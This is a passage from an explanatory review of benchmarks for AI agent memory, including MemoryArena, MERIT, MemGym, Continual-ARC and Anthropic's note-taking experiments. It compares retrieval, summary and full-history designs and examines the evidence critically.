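He and colleagues conclude that external memory helps consistently in web search and formal reasoning. The search results mostly support this. GPT-5-mini completes 6 per cent of the searches when it reads its whole history, 28 per cent with BM25 and 24 per cent with Mem0. In formal reasoning, however, every dedicated memory system scores below GPT-5-mini on its own. Embedding retrieval does slightly better than GPT-5-mini in mathematics and GraphRAG does better in physics, but a single physics task changes the score by five points.

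The advantage in search probably comes from length, as it did in MemoryAgentBench and AMA-Bench. In *MemoryLake on MemoryArena*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that the median record of a single search session was 58,217 tokens long. With about seven sessions per task, a full history could reach several hundred thousand tokens, far more than the table of tasks suggests.

When the history is short, it is hard to do better than reading all of it. MemoryArena repeated part of its study with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent. In travel planning, the agent satisfied 89 per cent of constraints with the whole history in its prompt, but between 12 and 47 per cent with the four retrieval and memory systems tested. Even with the whole history, it completed no group's trip. Reading everything was also faster, with GPT-5-mini sessions taking 74 seconds on average, compared with between 90 and 133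 seconds with the other systems.

#### The comparison with LoCoMo

Mem0's self-reported score on LoCoMo is 92.5 per cent, but it averages 13 per cent success across MemoryArena's five domains. A high LoCoMo score therefore doesn't predict that an agent will finish tasks like MemoryArena's. But memory accounts for only part of this gap, because LoCoMo marks each question separately and requires no research-level mathematics.

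Shopping also requires six correct choices in a row. If an agent got each purchase right 58 per cent of the time and the purchases were independent, it would complete only about 4 per cent of bundles (0.58⁶). At 79 per cent per purchase, it would complete 24 per cent. An agent can therefore do moderately well on individual purchases and still have a success rate near zero, so PS is the better measure for comparing systems on shopping tasks.

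### What a failure proves

A wrong purchase or booking can have several causes, and the published runs include examples of at least three. The agent that bought the low-profile mount failed because its memory system never gave it the fact it needed. In another run, GPT-5-mini had to buy the cheapest suitable face cream and took the first plausible one for $19.99, although a suitable cream cost $13.45. It could have avoided that mistake by looking at the other options, without remembering anything. In Jasmine's case, the long-context agent failed to use information it had. Rebecca's $48 lunch was in its prompt, but it still chose a $19 breakfast, even though the history was only about 20,000 characters long, which is short for a current model.

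ICML 2026 reviewers asked how much of the failure came from each source. He et al. replied that many of the memory systems are closed or too different from one another for a stage-by-stage breakdown, but they ran several checks.

To test whether early mistakes ruin later steps, the researchers put the correct outcomes of earlier subtasks into memory. Scores rose by no more than one percentage point in any of the four domains tested, so cascading errors explain little of the failure, at least for the three systems in this test.

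MemoryArena also compares travel constraints by how far back they reach. With the whole history in the prompt, the agent satisfied 48 per cent of constraints that depended on no earlier traveller's choice and 15 per cent of those at the end of a four-link chain of dependencies. No information was missing, so the drop must come from how the agent read the history and reasoned about it.

The most informative check gave the agent nearly ideal memory by putting the correct earlier outcomes and short summaries of how to reach them in its prompt. Success rose by 1.6 points in shopping, 5 in travel and 16 in mathematics. For web search, the paper reports a gain of 5 points, but the reply to reviewers reports 54. A gain of 5 would mean that most searches fail even with excellent memory, while a gain of 54 would mean that poor memory is the main obstacle in that domain. The reply describes the improvement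 as especially large for search, which fits the higher figure, but the discrepancy remains unresolved.

In the search tasks, an agent can also carry an early wrong guess through later sessions. In the paper's example, the first session asks for a person who took a BA at one university and postgraduate degrees elsewhere, and the agent answers "Barack Obama". It spends later sessions checking whether Obama got to name a location and attended a certain kind of convention, and finally gives Obama as the answer with 95 per cent confidence. A huge number of people meet the first condition, so the agent should have remembered the condition rather than the name.

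The last session also repeats the full original question, so the agent no longer needs memory to know the conditions. Ten of the 13 systems have a higher success rate than progress score in this domain, which would be strange if the last answer depended closely on the earlier ones. Memory can still help by supplying documents and findings from previous searches, but a correct final answer is weak evidence that the agent kept track of the whole chain.

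A simpler gap is that the main results include no agent without memory. Readers can therefore compare memory systems with each other, but can't tell how much any of them improved performance. The controls in MERIT, MemGym and Continual-ARC measure that improvement.

### A comparison by a company that sells memory

In August 2026, Zhan and colleagues compared four systems on all five domains, using GPT-5-mini and the same tasks for each system. The researchers all work for MemoryLake, the company whose product ranked first. They disclose this, report exact counts and do not claim statistical significance. The table shows how many tasks each system completed.

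| Domain | Tasks | MemoryLake | Mem0 | Embedding RAG | Whole history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 40 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Physics | 20 | 12 | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| Travel | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shopping | 150 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Web search | 20 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

MemoryLake keeps confirmed conclusions separate from supporting evidence and gives the conclusions priority in later prompts. This design makes sense for proofs, where the agent needs the exact result of an earlier step. MemoryLake's success rate averages 20.5 per cent across the five domains, against 13.6 per cent for the whole-history baseline.

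That lead is 25 completed tasks against 17, out of 260. In mathematics and web search, MemoryLake is one task ahead of Mem0, and in physics it is three ahead of the whole-history baseline. When Zhan and colleagues ran MemoryLake on the same 20 searches with two different output limits, it scored 20 per cent with one and 15 per cent with the other, so a lead of one task could easily be chance. The 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap in every domain. These results are only weak evidence that MemoryLake is better, and the company's interest weakens it further.

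Success rates in travel and shopping can't separate the systems. Partial scores are more informative in travel, where the whole-history baseline satisfied 53 per cent of the added constraints, embedding RAG 46, MemoryLake 43 and Mem0 27. In shopping, the three best systems each got about 30 per cent of purchases right, with only 0.4 points between them, and their order changed on a smaller sample. Choosing at random from the five listed products would get about 20 per cent right. He and colleagues report 58 per cent for GPT-5-mini on the same 150 bundles, nearly twice as much, so the two studies must differ in how they ran the agent or scored its purchases.

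In the unmodified web search run, Mem0 never reached a final question and scored 0 out of 20. Its service rejects any single write above 100,000 tokens, and some search sessions were longer than that. When Zhan and colleagues cut long records to fit, keeping only 30 per cent of the text, Mem0 completed three searches and got the highest progress score of the four systems in this domain. Storing a full search transcript may do more harm than good, but the study can't confirm this because the other systems didn't get shortened records.

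They also found a fault in the benchmark's code that can affect anyone's search scores. When an agent gave no answer, the program sent the LLM judge the entire run record, which was too long for it to process. The task was then left out of the results instead of counting as a failure, so a system that often fails to answer could score higher than it should.

### Evo-Memory: separate tasks in a row

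Tasks run in sequence can still be independent of one another. *Evo-Memory* (Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues, 2025) takes existing datasets of independent tasks and presents each as a stream. The datasets include exam questions in mathematics and science, tool-use problems, and simulated worlds such as ALFWorld's households. After each task, the agent learns whether it succeeded and can store the experience for later.

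Evo-Memory tests whether agents get better with practice, while MemoryArena mostly tests whether they carry forward particular facts and results. An ALFWorld agent in Evo-Memory that has worked out how to heat an object in one kitchen can reuse the method in the next, but it can also solve the next task without that memory. In a MemoryArena shopping task, an agent may need the size of a television from an earlier session, which the current instruction doesn't include.

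Wei and colleagues found large gains from practice in the simulated worlds. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the success rate on ALFWorld was 50 per cent for a baseline that kept its history and 51 per cent for Mem0. It rose to 74 per cent with ExpRAG, which retrieves the most similar past tasks with their solutions and outcomes, and to 92 per cent with ReMem, which also lets the agent prune and reorganise its memory while it works. On the exam and tool-use questions, ExpRAG raised the average score only from 54 to 59 per cent, and ReMem raised it to 58 per cent.

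ReMem tended to improve results more on datasets whose tasks resembled each other, with a correlation between similarity and improvement of 0.72 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.56 with Claude. Task order also affected scores. On two of the simulated worlds, ExpRAG averaged 69 per cent when hard tasks came first and 57 per cent when easy tasks came first. A score on a task stream like this therefore depends partly on which tasks the testers chose and how they ordered them.

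ReasoningBank stores lessons instead of records, which could help with a series of similar problems but doesn't suit tasks that depend on details from earlier sessions. In MemoryArena, it had the lowest partial scores of any system in both shopping and travel. Its notes for one search task included the advice to ask for a more specific identifier when a query is ambiguous. That advice is reasonable, but an agent choosing a wall mount needs to know which soundbar it bought earlier, and a general lesson doesn't record that.

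## MERIT, MemGym and Continual-ARC: measuring what memory adds to a task

A success rate like MemoryArena's can misrepresent a memory system. Suppose an agent needs the time of the nightly backup to schedule a new job. It may succeed without memory by opening backup.conf again, or it may remember the time correctly and still fail because it schedules the job for the wrong day.

Three benchmarks from 2026 measure what memory adds to a task in different ways. MERIT sets tasks that an agent can't complete without a fact from an earlier session. MemGym runs the same model on the same tasks with and without a memory system. Continual-ARC compares an agent with an identical one whose memory is empty at the start of every task.

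### MERIT: facts the agent can't look up

*When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) tests agents on customer support, IT operations and personal assistance. An agent works through four to six sessions, called episodes, using tools that read and change a small database. In one episode, a customer might agree on a partial refund with the agent and tell it not to pay yet. In a later episode, the customer asks for the refund without repeating the amount. A program then checks whether the right refund is in the database.

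Before any agent runs, an automated leak check confirms that the amount isn't in the later episode's instructions or the starting database. Each such value is also unique within its series, so an agent can't get the right number from an unrelated task.

A second safeguard, delta scoring, counts a success only if the database becomes correct during the episode. Mishra and Mishra added it after some agents paid refunds too early and then got credit in the later episode for doing nothing. The rule is a little harsh, since an agent that acts too soon has made a mistake but hasn't forgotten anything. It affected only 22 tasks in the pilot's 9,940 episodes.

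In the pilot, GPT-4.1 mini without memory completed none of the tasks that depended on an earlier fact and 83 to 100 per cent of those that didn't. The dependent tasks therefore require memory, but the work is otherwise easy enough for this model.

Mishra and Mishra ran 23,440 episodes for $42.57 and compared five kinds of memory: the full history, embedding retrieval, a running summary, a fact store that overwrites old values, and a hybrid of the fact store and retrieval. They tested their own simple versions of each, not products such as Mem0. When a task needed one fact that never changed, memory raised the success rate from 0 to between 55 and 100 per cent. On harder tasks, where an agent had to combine several facts, retrieval scored 30 per cent in customer support and the fact store scored 40 per cent in IT operations.

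#### Facts that change

In the hardest tasks, the customer revises the amount before the agent has to use it. Each cell gives the percentage of these tasks the agent completed in customer support, IT operations and personal assistance, in that order.

| Memory | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| Running summary | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 90 / 100 | 98 / 80 / 100 |
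| Fact store | 100 / 100 / 70 | 100 / 100 / 90 | 93 / 90 / 90 |
| Embedding retrieval | 90 / 95 / 30 | 70 / 45 / 60 | 70 / 38 / 37 |

Retrieval is clearly the least reliable, and it fails in different places with different models. The evidence is weaker for Mishra and Mishra's claim that it is also unpredictable between random seeds. In the worst case, scores on the same kind of task were 45, 90 and 75 per cent. But the average gap between seeds was only 16 points, and samples of about 20 tasks would produce much of that by chance.

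This is the opposite of the result on chat questions, where plain retrieval handled updates better than note-taking. One likely reason is that MERIT's retrieval returns the old and new values together without indicating which is more recent. Adding dates to the retrieved records might fix much of the problem, but the study doesn't include that test.

#### Finding a fact and acting on it

In the pilot, embedding retrieval gave GPT-4.1 mini the current value in 55 of the updated-fact tasks, and the agent acted on it in 30 of them (55 per cent). The scores imply that there were about 60 such tasks, so retrieval missed the current value in only about five, and most failures came after retrieval had succeeded. Replacing keyword search with embeddings only slightly raised the share of correctly retrieved values that the agent acted on, from 47 to 55 per cent.

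This is one of MERIT's most useful findings, but the exact figure is uncertain. It comes from one small model with one kind of memory, and 30 out of 55 is compatible with a true rate from about 42 to 67 per cent. A program also decided whether the agent had used a value by searching for it in the agent's tool calls. A human marker disagreed with the program in 7 of 100 cases, each time judging that the agent had used the value. "Ignored" is also a strong word for an agent that received two conflicting amounts and picked the wrong one.

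With the full history in its prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 75 per cent of the updated refund tasks, while the three weaker models completed all of them. In the tasks it failed, it quoted the new amount correctly but declined to pay and asked for a supervisor to confirm, because the only evidence for the change was its own earlier messages repeating what the customer had told it. MERIT scores this as a failure, though many shops would want an agent to do it. Memory wasn't to blame, since nothing was missing from the prompt.

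#### Success per dollar

MERIT measures the cost of every model call, including those that write and search the memory, and divides the gain in success by the extra cost:

```
marginal utility per dollar = (success with memory − success without)
                              / (cost with memory − cost without)
```

For single-fact tasks in customer support, the fact store raises success from 0 to 1.00 and the cost per episode from $0.00046 to $0.00066. Dividing the gain in success by the added cost gives 1.00 / 0.00020 = 5,000, or 4,839 with the paper's unrounded costs. Retrieval gives 0.90 / 0.00027, or about 3,300. Giving the model the full history adds $0.00080, so even a perfect success rate would yield only 1,250. The costs are averages over all episodes, including those that need no memory, so 4,839 is not the actual number of extra tasks completed per dollar.

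When costs are this low, the ratio is a poor guide to which memory to use, and accuracy should decide. If a correct refund is worth a dollar to the shop, raising success from 90 to 100 per cent is worth ten cents per refund, while the most expensive memory adds less than a tenth of a cent per episode. The ratio would matter more for long histories, but an episode in MERIT uses only about 2,900 tokens even with the full history in the prompt.

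MERIT was built by two independent researchers using scripted users and invented companies, and its scores depend heavily on implementation details. Changing how the fact store extracted facts cut its score on multi-fact IT tasks from 100 to 40 per cent. Replacing a summary that cut off old text with one written by a language model raised success on updated refunds from 0 to 100 per cent. The table above is therefore better evidence about these versions than about summaries or fact stores in general. The leak check is sounder than the rankings, because it means an agent that completes a dependent task almost certainly got the fact from memory.

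### MemGym: the same model with and without a memory system

MemGym includes three existing sets of agent tasks, whether or not those tasks need memory, and two new sets that Xu and colleagues built. The existing tasks are fixing bugs in code (SWE-Gym), serving a simulated customer with tools (τ²-bench) and using web applications such as email and payments (WebArena-Infinity). The new tasks are answering questions about code and answering questions that require a chain of research searches.

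A memory module rewrites the agent's prompt once the record of the task passes 100 messages or 32,000 tokens. Both sides of each comparison use the same model, so a difference in score can't come from one memory system having a better model. In the three existing settings, the agent "without memory" evidently still has its raw history in the prompt, so these settings compare the original record with a summary of it, whereas MERIT uses a baseline agent that knows nothing of earlier episodes.

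| Setting | Model | Memory | Tasks | Without (%) | With (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | summary | 1,041 | 42.8 | 42.8 |
| Coding | Claude Haiku 4.5 | summary | 1,003 | 44.0 | 43.0 |
| Coding | GPT-OSS-120B | summary | 1,003 | 22.3 | 19.1 |
| Tool dialogue | Claude Haiku 4.5 | summary | 288 | 50.0 | 58.7 |
| Tool dialogue | Claude Haiku 4.5 | structured summary | 288 | 57.6 | 60.1 |
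| Web | Claude Haiku 4.5 | summary | 140 | 34.3 | 35.0 |
| Web | Claude Haiku 4.5 | structured summary | 140 | 34.3 | 38.6 |

Xu and colleagues explain the pattern by how hard it is to recover lost information. A coding agent can reopen a file, so a summary that leaves something out does little harm. A customer's earlier request, or the list of emails already dealt with, may exist only in the history. The explanation makes sense, and the coding result comes from over a thousand tasks per model.

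The gains in the other two settings are much less certain. The two dialogue rows use the same model and apparently the same 288 tasks, yet their scores without memory are 50.0 and 57.6. That 7.6-point difference is almost as large as the best reported gain, 8.7 points. On the web tasks, the larger gain is six tasks out of 140.

#### The two sets built for MemGym

For the research questions, Xu and colleagues replace the names, numbers and years in the documents with invented ones. Without this step, leading models scored 0.70 to 0.85 from what they had learned in training. The paper says that scores without memory then drop to nearly zero, but this is true only of the longest chains:

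| Memory | 3 links | 4 links | 5 or 6 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 0.709 | 0.540 | 0.518 |
| MemoryBank | 0.699 | 0.537 | 0.482 |
| Embedding RAG | 0.753 | 0.537 | 0.442 |
| BM25 | 0.808 | 0.555 | 0.425 |
| None | 0.330 | 0.290 | 0.009 |

A model with no memory scores 0.33 on the shortest chains, so part of every score on those chains may not come from memory. MemGym reports this baseline, which readers can subtract.

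A-Mem also leads on the code questions at the largest size, 500,000 tokens, scoring 0.75 against 0.20 with no memory. On the longest research chains, it is only 3.6 points ahead of MemoryBank, and only 117 questions have chains that long, although Xu and colleagues describe its lead under pressure as comfortable. The MemGym and A-Mem teams are mostly different, but they share Wujiang Xu and Kai Mei, which is another reason for caution.

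The filter for the research set's questions also favours memory systems. It keeps a question only if a model does at least as well with selected notes as with the full text. This removes flawed questions, but also any that a model answers better by reading everything, so the set can't fairly test whether an agent needs a memory system.

#### A cheap substitute for running the task

One coding run with Claude Sonnet 4.5 costs $2.10. Xu and colleagues estimate that comparing five memory systems in four settings, with three seeds of 100 runs, would cost $6,300, so they trained a small model, MemRM, to predict whether compressing the history at a given moment will change what the agent does. Each prediction takes under a second, compared with about ten minutes for a coding run.

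On coding histories from repositories it hadn't seen, MemRM had an AUROC of 0.985, meaning it would rate a randomly chosen safe compression above a randomly chosen harmful one 98.5 per cent of the time. On web histories, it reached 0.75, and only after a rule had set aside four-fifths of the cases. Over all the unfamiliar cases, it did little better than chance. So the saving is real only for coding, where summaries hardly affected the results.

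### Continual-ARC: an agent whose memory is wiped

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) tests whether an agent gets better at work it has done before. It uses ARC puzzles, in which a hidden rule turns one coloured grid into another and the solver has to infer the rule from examples. The main stream of puzzles has 25 rules, and each comes up eight times with a new grid, often after a long gap. Because the grid is new each time, saving the rule helps a lot but saving an old answer does not.

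An agent can ask for up to eight examples per grid and submit up to eight wrong answers. Each example or wrong answer adds one penalty point, and an unsolved grid counts as the full 16. The benchmark needs this count because an agent can solve every grid without learning anything. GLM-5.3 Flash solved nearly every grid, so its success rate alone would not have shown that it kept asking for examples of rules it had already met.

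The control is the same agent on the same grids, with its memory wiped before each one. If *U*₀ is the average share of the budget that the wiped agent uses and *U* is the share used by the agent with memory, then

```
share saved = (U₀ − U) / U₀
```

Once every rule had appeared, GLM used 17.5 per cent of the budget per solved grid with its memory wiped and 13.6 per cent with memory, a relative reduction of 22 per cent. An agent that remembered every rule perfectly would use none of the budget, a reduction of 100 per cent.

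After the stream, Lenton and colleagues froze each agent and gave it four new grids for each rule. The table shows the percentage saved. GLM and Qwen ran in prime-agent, a program that gives a model tools and a place to store notes. The last two rows instead show simpler systems for comparison.

| What carries over between grids | Qwen3.5-9B | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own notes | −1 | 25 |
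| Notes, with instructions to save and reuse a tested program for each rule | 3 | 74 |
| Every example already paid for, shown again automatically | 37 | 44 |
| A library that saves and runs programs automatically | 65 | 81 |

Both models saved less by using their own notes than by being shown the old examples again. The 25 for GLM is an average over three runs, but the paper's main table lists 12, so the size of that saving is uncertain.

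On 100 puzzles with new rules, none of the systems that stored notes or programs saved a measurable amount. Training Qwen's weights to imitate GLM saved 29 per cent and raised the number of puzzles it solved from 18 to about 50. Some of that increase came from learning to use prime-agent, since untrained Qwen solved 31 of the same puzzles in a simple loop without tools.

The wiped agent is the right control because wiping only the memory keeps the tools, the instructions and the model the same. As that last number shows, comparing Qwen with notes in prime-agent against plain Qwen would have suggested that the notes made it worse, when the tools were the problem.

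Unlike tasks in real work, every grid comes with a label that identifies its rule, so an agent never has to recognise that an old problem has returned. Most of the runs used two fairly small models on the easiest of three puzzle sets. Some of prime-agent's built-in skills failed to load, so its results may understate what it can do. The three researchers work for Unify, which builds agent systems, but none of the systems tested is Unify's.

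### What agents choose to keep

The wiped-memory control measures how much memory helped but doesn't explain why it helped so little, so Lenton and colleagues read the stored notes. GLM had written down a rule for every puzzle, but prime-agent showed it only six notes at a time and picked them before the puzzle was known. GLM received the right rule on 40 of 154 returns. In MERIT, by contrast, the agent was usually shown the right fact but often didn't use it.

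OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna had different problems in three such programs. In prime-agent, it never marked a note for use in later sessions. In hermes-agent, it stored general advice that didn't reduce its spending. Openclaw never retrieved an earlier correct answer. Instructions to save a tested program for each rule raised the savings to between 62 and 72 per cent in all three, so they could store and retrieve what was needed.

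Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) reports experiments on what Claude models store in their notes. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 describes them in detail in *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026). In one experiment, Claude models played Pokémon Red with a folder for notes. After about 10,000 steps, the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 files, including one for every battle and every item, and had won one badge. Claude Fable 5 had written nine files and a main page, and had won four badges.

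Fable 5 left out anything the screen would show again, such as its money or position. It kept plans, routes and rules it had tested. For instance, after failing to catch a weak Pokémon with seven balls in a row, it noted that changing its button timing had worked. Sonnet 3.7's detailed records kept going out of date, and at one point it created six files and deleted nine in 17 steps without moving in the game.

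The two folders illustrate selective memory well, but the badges don't measure its value. Fable 5 is a far stronger model, so even without notes it would probably have got further than Sonnet 3.7.

A second Pokémon experiment is closer to a controlled test because it compared two versions of Claude's notes folder that differed only in the correction of one error. Claude had recorded a building on the wrong side of a mountain, and so it kept going back the way it had come. In an offline review, which Anthropic calls dreaming, Claude compared its notes with the record of play and corrected the error. With the corrected notes, Claude crossed the mountain and reached the next city, but with the original notes it fell back three times and never got there. The experiment covered only one error in one game.

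Anthropic also tested models on a series of database questions. Each question came in a new session, and only a notes folder carried over. After answering, Claude saw the correct answer and could write a note. Claude Sonnet 4.6 left scattered guesses about what had gone wrong. Claude Opus 5 usually recorded a rule, how it knew the rule was right, and a warning about mistakes to avoid. Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 also wrote tested rules. They scored about the same as Opus 5 with memory but slightly higher without it, so memory added slightly less for them, which the scores with memory alone wouldn't show.

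The effect of instructions depended on the model. Sonnet 4.6 read its notes less than half the time before answering, and telling it to read them and test its guesses nearly doubled its score. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) gives figures of 0.364 and 0.641 for what appears to be the same test. Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 did well when told only that a folder existed, but a rule to record only failures removed most of the benefit they got from memory.

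Anthropic concludes that strong models should decide for themselves what to store, while Continual-ARC found that most agents needed detailed instructions. These results are compatible, because a good instruction can supply a method the model wouldn't have thought of, while a bad one can stop it from saving something useful. The agents also received different feedback, since Anthropic's learned the correct answer after every question and the ARC agents learned only whether they were right.

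## How rankings of memory designs change from one benchmark to another

Designers usually test a memory system on only one or two benchmarks, most often on chats. *Harness the Memory* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the evaluations of 52 published systems. Two chat benchmarks, LoCoMo and LongMemEval, accounted for 62 per cent of all system-benchmark pairings, and half of the systems had results from one benchmark and no cost figures. This matters because the few studies that run the same systems on several kinds of test suggest that a system that leads on chats often doesn't lead on agents' logs.

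### Ten methods on twelve tests

In June 2026, Chen and colleagues tested ten methods on chats, a document collection, three of AMA-Bench's domains, the four parts of MemoryAgentBench, and three sets of tasks in which the agent acts. Nearly all the methods used Qwen3-32B to build the memory and to answer.

DCI-Lite, a search agent by Li and colleagues, keeps the history as raw text and searches it with grep, and a second version adds summaries. LightMem stores compressed summaries, while PlugMem keeps the raw record alongside separate stores of facts and procedures. Mem-T and MemRL use reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to improve how they manage memory. HotpotQA is an older set of questions about Wikipedia, and here each method had to find the answers among 9,811 passages.

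| Method | LoCoMo | HotpotQA | Household logs | Web logs | Database logs | ALFWorld tasks | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem-T | 66.5 | 63.5 | 26.0 | 32.1 | 10.0 | 38.3 | 6.06 |
| LightMem | 62.0 | 78.5 | 9.4 | 25.3 | 15.6 | 43.3 | 5.11 |
| Long context | 61.5 | 58.0 | 26.9 | 43.9 | 35.4 | 46.7 | 4.00 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 58.0 | 83.5 | 10.9 | 28.6 | 23.0 | 40.0 | 4.17 |
| SimpleMem | 56.5 | 70.5 | 8.3 | 18.2 | 13.8 | 43.3 | 6.83 |
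| AMA-Agent | 54.5 | 78.0 | 10.0 | 31.0 | 22.9 | 31.7 | 6.61 |
| PlugMem | 53.0 | 63.5 | 25.0 | 16.7 | 18.1 | 33.3 | 6.94 |
| MemRL | 47.5 | 62.0 | 5.4 | 29.9 | 18.8 | 36.7 | 7.33 |
| DCI-Lite with summaries | 46.5 | 89.0 | 30.8 | 38.1 | 27.2 | 40.0 | 4.28 |
| DCI-Lite | 45.0 | 87.5 | 32.2 | 37.2 | 25.5 | 41.7 | 3.67 |

DCI-Lite comes last on LoCoMo and first on the household-robot logs. LightMem goes the other way, from second to eighth. A rank correlation puts a number on this. It is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. Chen and colleagues don't report one, but it follows from their scores, where *d* is the difference between a method's two ranks and *n* is the number of methods:

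```
ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))
  = 1 − 6 × 204 / 990
  ≈ −0.24
```

With only ten methods, the data are compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.75 to 0.46. The measured correlation is negative only because of the two versions of DCI-Lite, and across the other eight methods it is +0.5.

The rest of the table supports this pattern. The same calculation gives −0.13 between LoCoMo and the web logs and −0.45 between LoCoMo and the database logs, while the three log domains correlate with each other at 0.56 to 0.67. A method that does well on one kind of log is therefore somewhat more likely to do well on another, but doing well on LoCoMo doesn't seem to make that more likely. When Chen and colleagues reran nine of the methods with a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, the correlation between LoCoMo and the household logs was −0.20.

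Mem-T ranks first on LoCoMo, but its scores come from a specially trained model with 4 billion parameters, so its lead may reflect the training as much as the memory design. The LoCoMo sample also had only 200 questions, and Mem-T answered nine more of them correctly than LightMem did.

DCI-Lite has the best average rank, so Chen and colleagues conclude that it generalises best. The average covers nine entries, with MemoryAgentBench counted once. Three of the nine are acting tests, on which they report that most methods differ by no more than chance. If only the other six ranks are averaged, long context comes first at 3.5, followed by DCI-Lite with summaries at 3.9 and plain DCI-Lite at 4.2. The study is therefore stronger evidence that no design is best on every benchmark than that agentic search is best overall.

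### What a graph leaves out

One of AMA-Bench's web questions asks at which step the agent returned from a product page and how many times it had scrolled before that. HippoRAG's graph stores only relations between two things, so it can't record step numbers or scrolls. Chen and colleagues call this a representation-level failure, and the only remedy is for the graph to record more kinds of information.

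To measure this loss, they took 60 questions about the logs and had OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, examine everything each system had stored. The answer was recoverable for 10 per cent of questions with HippoRAG, 35 per cent with SimpleMem, 83 per cent with AMA-Agent and 98 per cent with PlugMem.

PlugMem keeps the raw record, so its 98 per cent is unsurprising, but it scores only 25, 17 and 18 per cent on the three log domains. For each question, a router picks one of its three stores by similarity and returns a compact note. If the answer is a detail from step 41, say, the note won't contain it, and the answering model can't retrieve more, whereas DCI-Lite can search again when its first search fails.

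Both figures should be interpreted cautiously. Chen and colleagues describe recoverability as an upper limit on retrieval performance, but HippoRAG scores 29 per cent on the web logs and 23 per cent on the database logs, well above its supposed limit of 10 per cent. Guessing may account for part of this. HippoRAG 2 also keeps the original passages, and it lost only 9 points during construction in Zhao and colleagues' needle experiment, so the 10 per cent figure probably measures what can be recovered from the graph alone.

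Poor retrieval explains only part of the gap between PlugMem's 98 on the recoverability test and its benchmark scores. GPT-5.5 with extra reasoning did the recoverability test, while Qwen3-32B, a weaker model, answered the benchmark questions. When Qwen3-32B read the logs directly, it averaged 35 per cent over the three domains, compared with 20 per cent for PlugMem. Poor retrieval may explain those 15 points, and Qwen3-32B's difficulty with reading and reasoning explains most of the rest.

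### Length, and questions that need several passages

Schema loss explains why graphs do badly on logs, but not why DCI-Lite does so badly on LoCoMo. Chen and colleagues offer two explanations, and the simpler one is length. A LoCoMo conversation fits in the model's context window, so the model can read it without leaving anything out, and long context beats DCI-Lite by 16.5 points. The HotpotQA passages don't fit, and DCI-Lite leads by 29.5 points on that benchmark.

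The HotpotQA comparison is less useful than it looks because the paper lists only about 900 tokens per question for the long-context baseline. That is enough for a few passages, so the baseline seems to have received almost none of the collection. Length doesn't explain the log results in AMA-Bench very well either. The web logs average 34,000 tokens and the household logs 26,000, yet long context beats DCI-Lite on the longer web logs and loses on the shorter household logs.

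The other explanation is that benchmarks differ in how often a question needs several pieces of text. Chen and colleagues measured what they call the structural rate, the share of questions whose answer a simple search can't recover from any single passage, chat turn or log step. A graph or a set of notes joins separate pieces in advance, so it should help most where this rate is high.

| Benchmark | Questions needing several pieces | Graph systems against DCI-Lite | Note systems against DCI-Lite |
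|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | 60.7% | +13.0 | +14.2 |
| HotpotQA | 17.7% | −15.4 | −13.0 |
| Household logs | 10.3% | −14.2 | −23.4 |
| Database logs | 8.6% | −7.0 | −10.8 |

The last two columns are differences in percentage points. Indexes do better on the one benchmark with a high rate and worse on the other three, as expected if the explanation is right, but four benchmarks are too few to establish a rule.

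The rates also disagree with the benchmarks' own labels. Only 14 per cent of LoCoMo's questions are labelled multi-hop, while Zhao and colleagues count 72 per cent of a sample of AMA-Bench's real-world questions as multi-hop. Part of the difference must come from the size of a piece. A chat turn is often one short sentence containing "it" or "last Saturday", which a reader can't understand without an earlier turn or the session's date. A single log step can contain a whole web page. If so, the structural rate partly measures how well a piece of text can be understood on its own, which would explain why notes with pronouns and dates filled in do well on chats.

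An experiment by Anthropic gives some independent support for the idea that the best memory design depends on the task. Claude Opus 5 answered 25 questions about company documents, either with search alone or with search and a wiki built from the documents. According to PyTorchKR's *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), its answers met 53 per cent of the marking criteria with search alone and 61 per cent with the wiki as well. With only 25 questions, the 8-point difference could easily be chance. The wiki brought no clear gain on another task, where one document usually held the answer.

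### How many questions repay the cost of an index

An index costs tokens to build, but several questions can share the cost:

```
cost per question = build cost / N + query cost
```

According to Chen and colleagues, LightMem's index becomes cheaper than DCI-Lite on AMA-Bench at about 2 questions per log, and HippoRAG's at about 32. AMA-Bench has 12 questions per log, so only LightMem's index is cheaper than DCI-Lite there.

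The figure for HippoRAG is doubtful because the same paper lists 12,800 tokens per HippoRAG query on AMA-Bench and 8,800 per DCI-Lite query. If those counts are right, HippoRAG always uses more tokens in total than DCI-Lite, however many questions share the build.

Token counts also don't predict waiting time well. HippoRAG took 12,564 seconds (about three and a half hours) to index 2,000 HotpotQA passages, compared with about 1,400 seconds for LightMem, because HippoRAG sends many small requests one after another. Chen and colleagues think that running these requests in parallel would remove most of the delay. AMA-Agent's delays are harder to fix because each search step depends on the previous one's result.

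LightMem soon costs less than DCI-Lite on the logs, but it answers 9 per cent of the household questions correctly, compared with 32 per cent for DCI-Lite.

### AMA-Agent in the rerun

AMA-Agent beat plain reading by 5.4 points in Zhao and colleagues' results. In the rerun, which also used Qwen3-32B and AMA-Bench's questions, it trailed plain reading in all three log domains, by 17 points on household logs, 13 on web logs and 12.5 on database logs.

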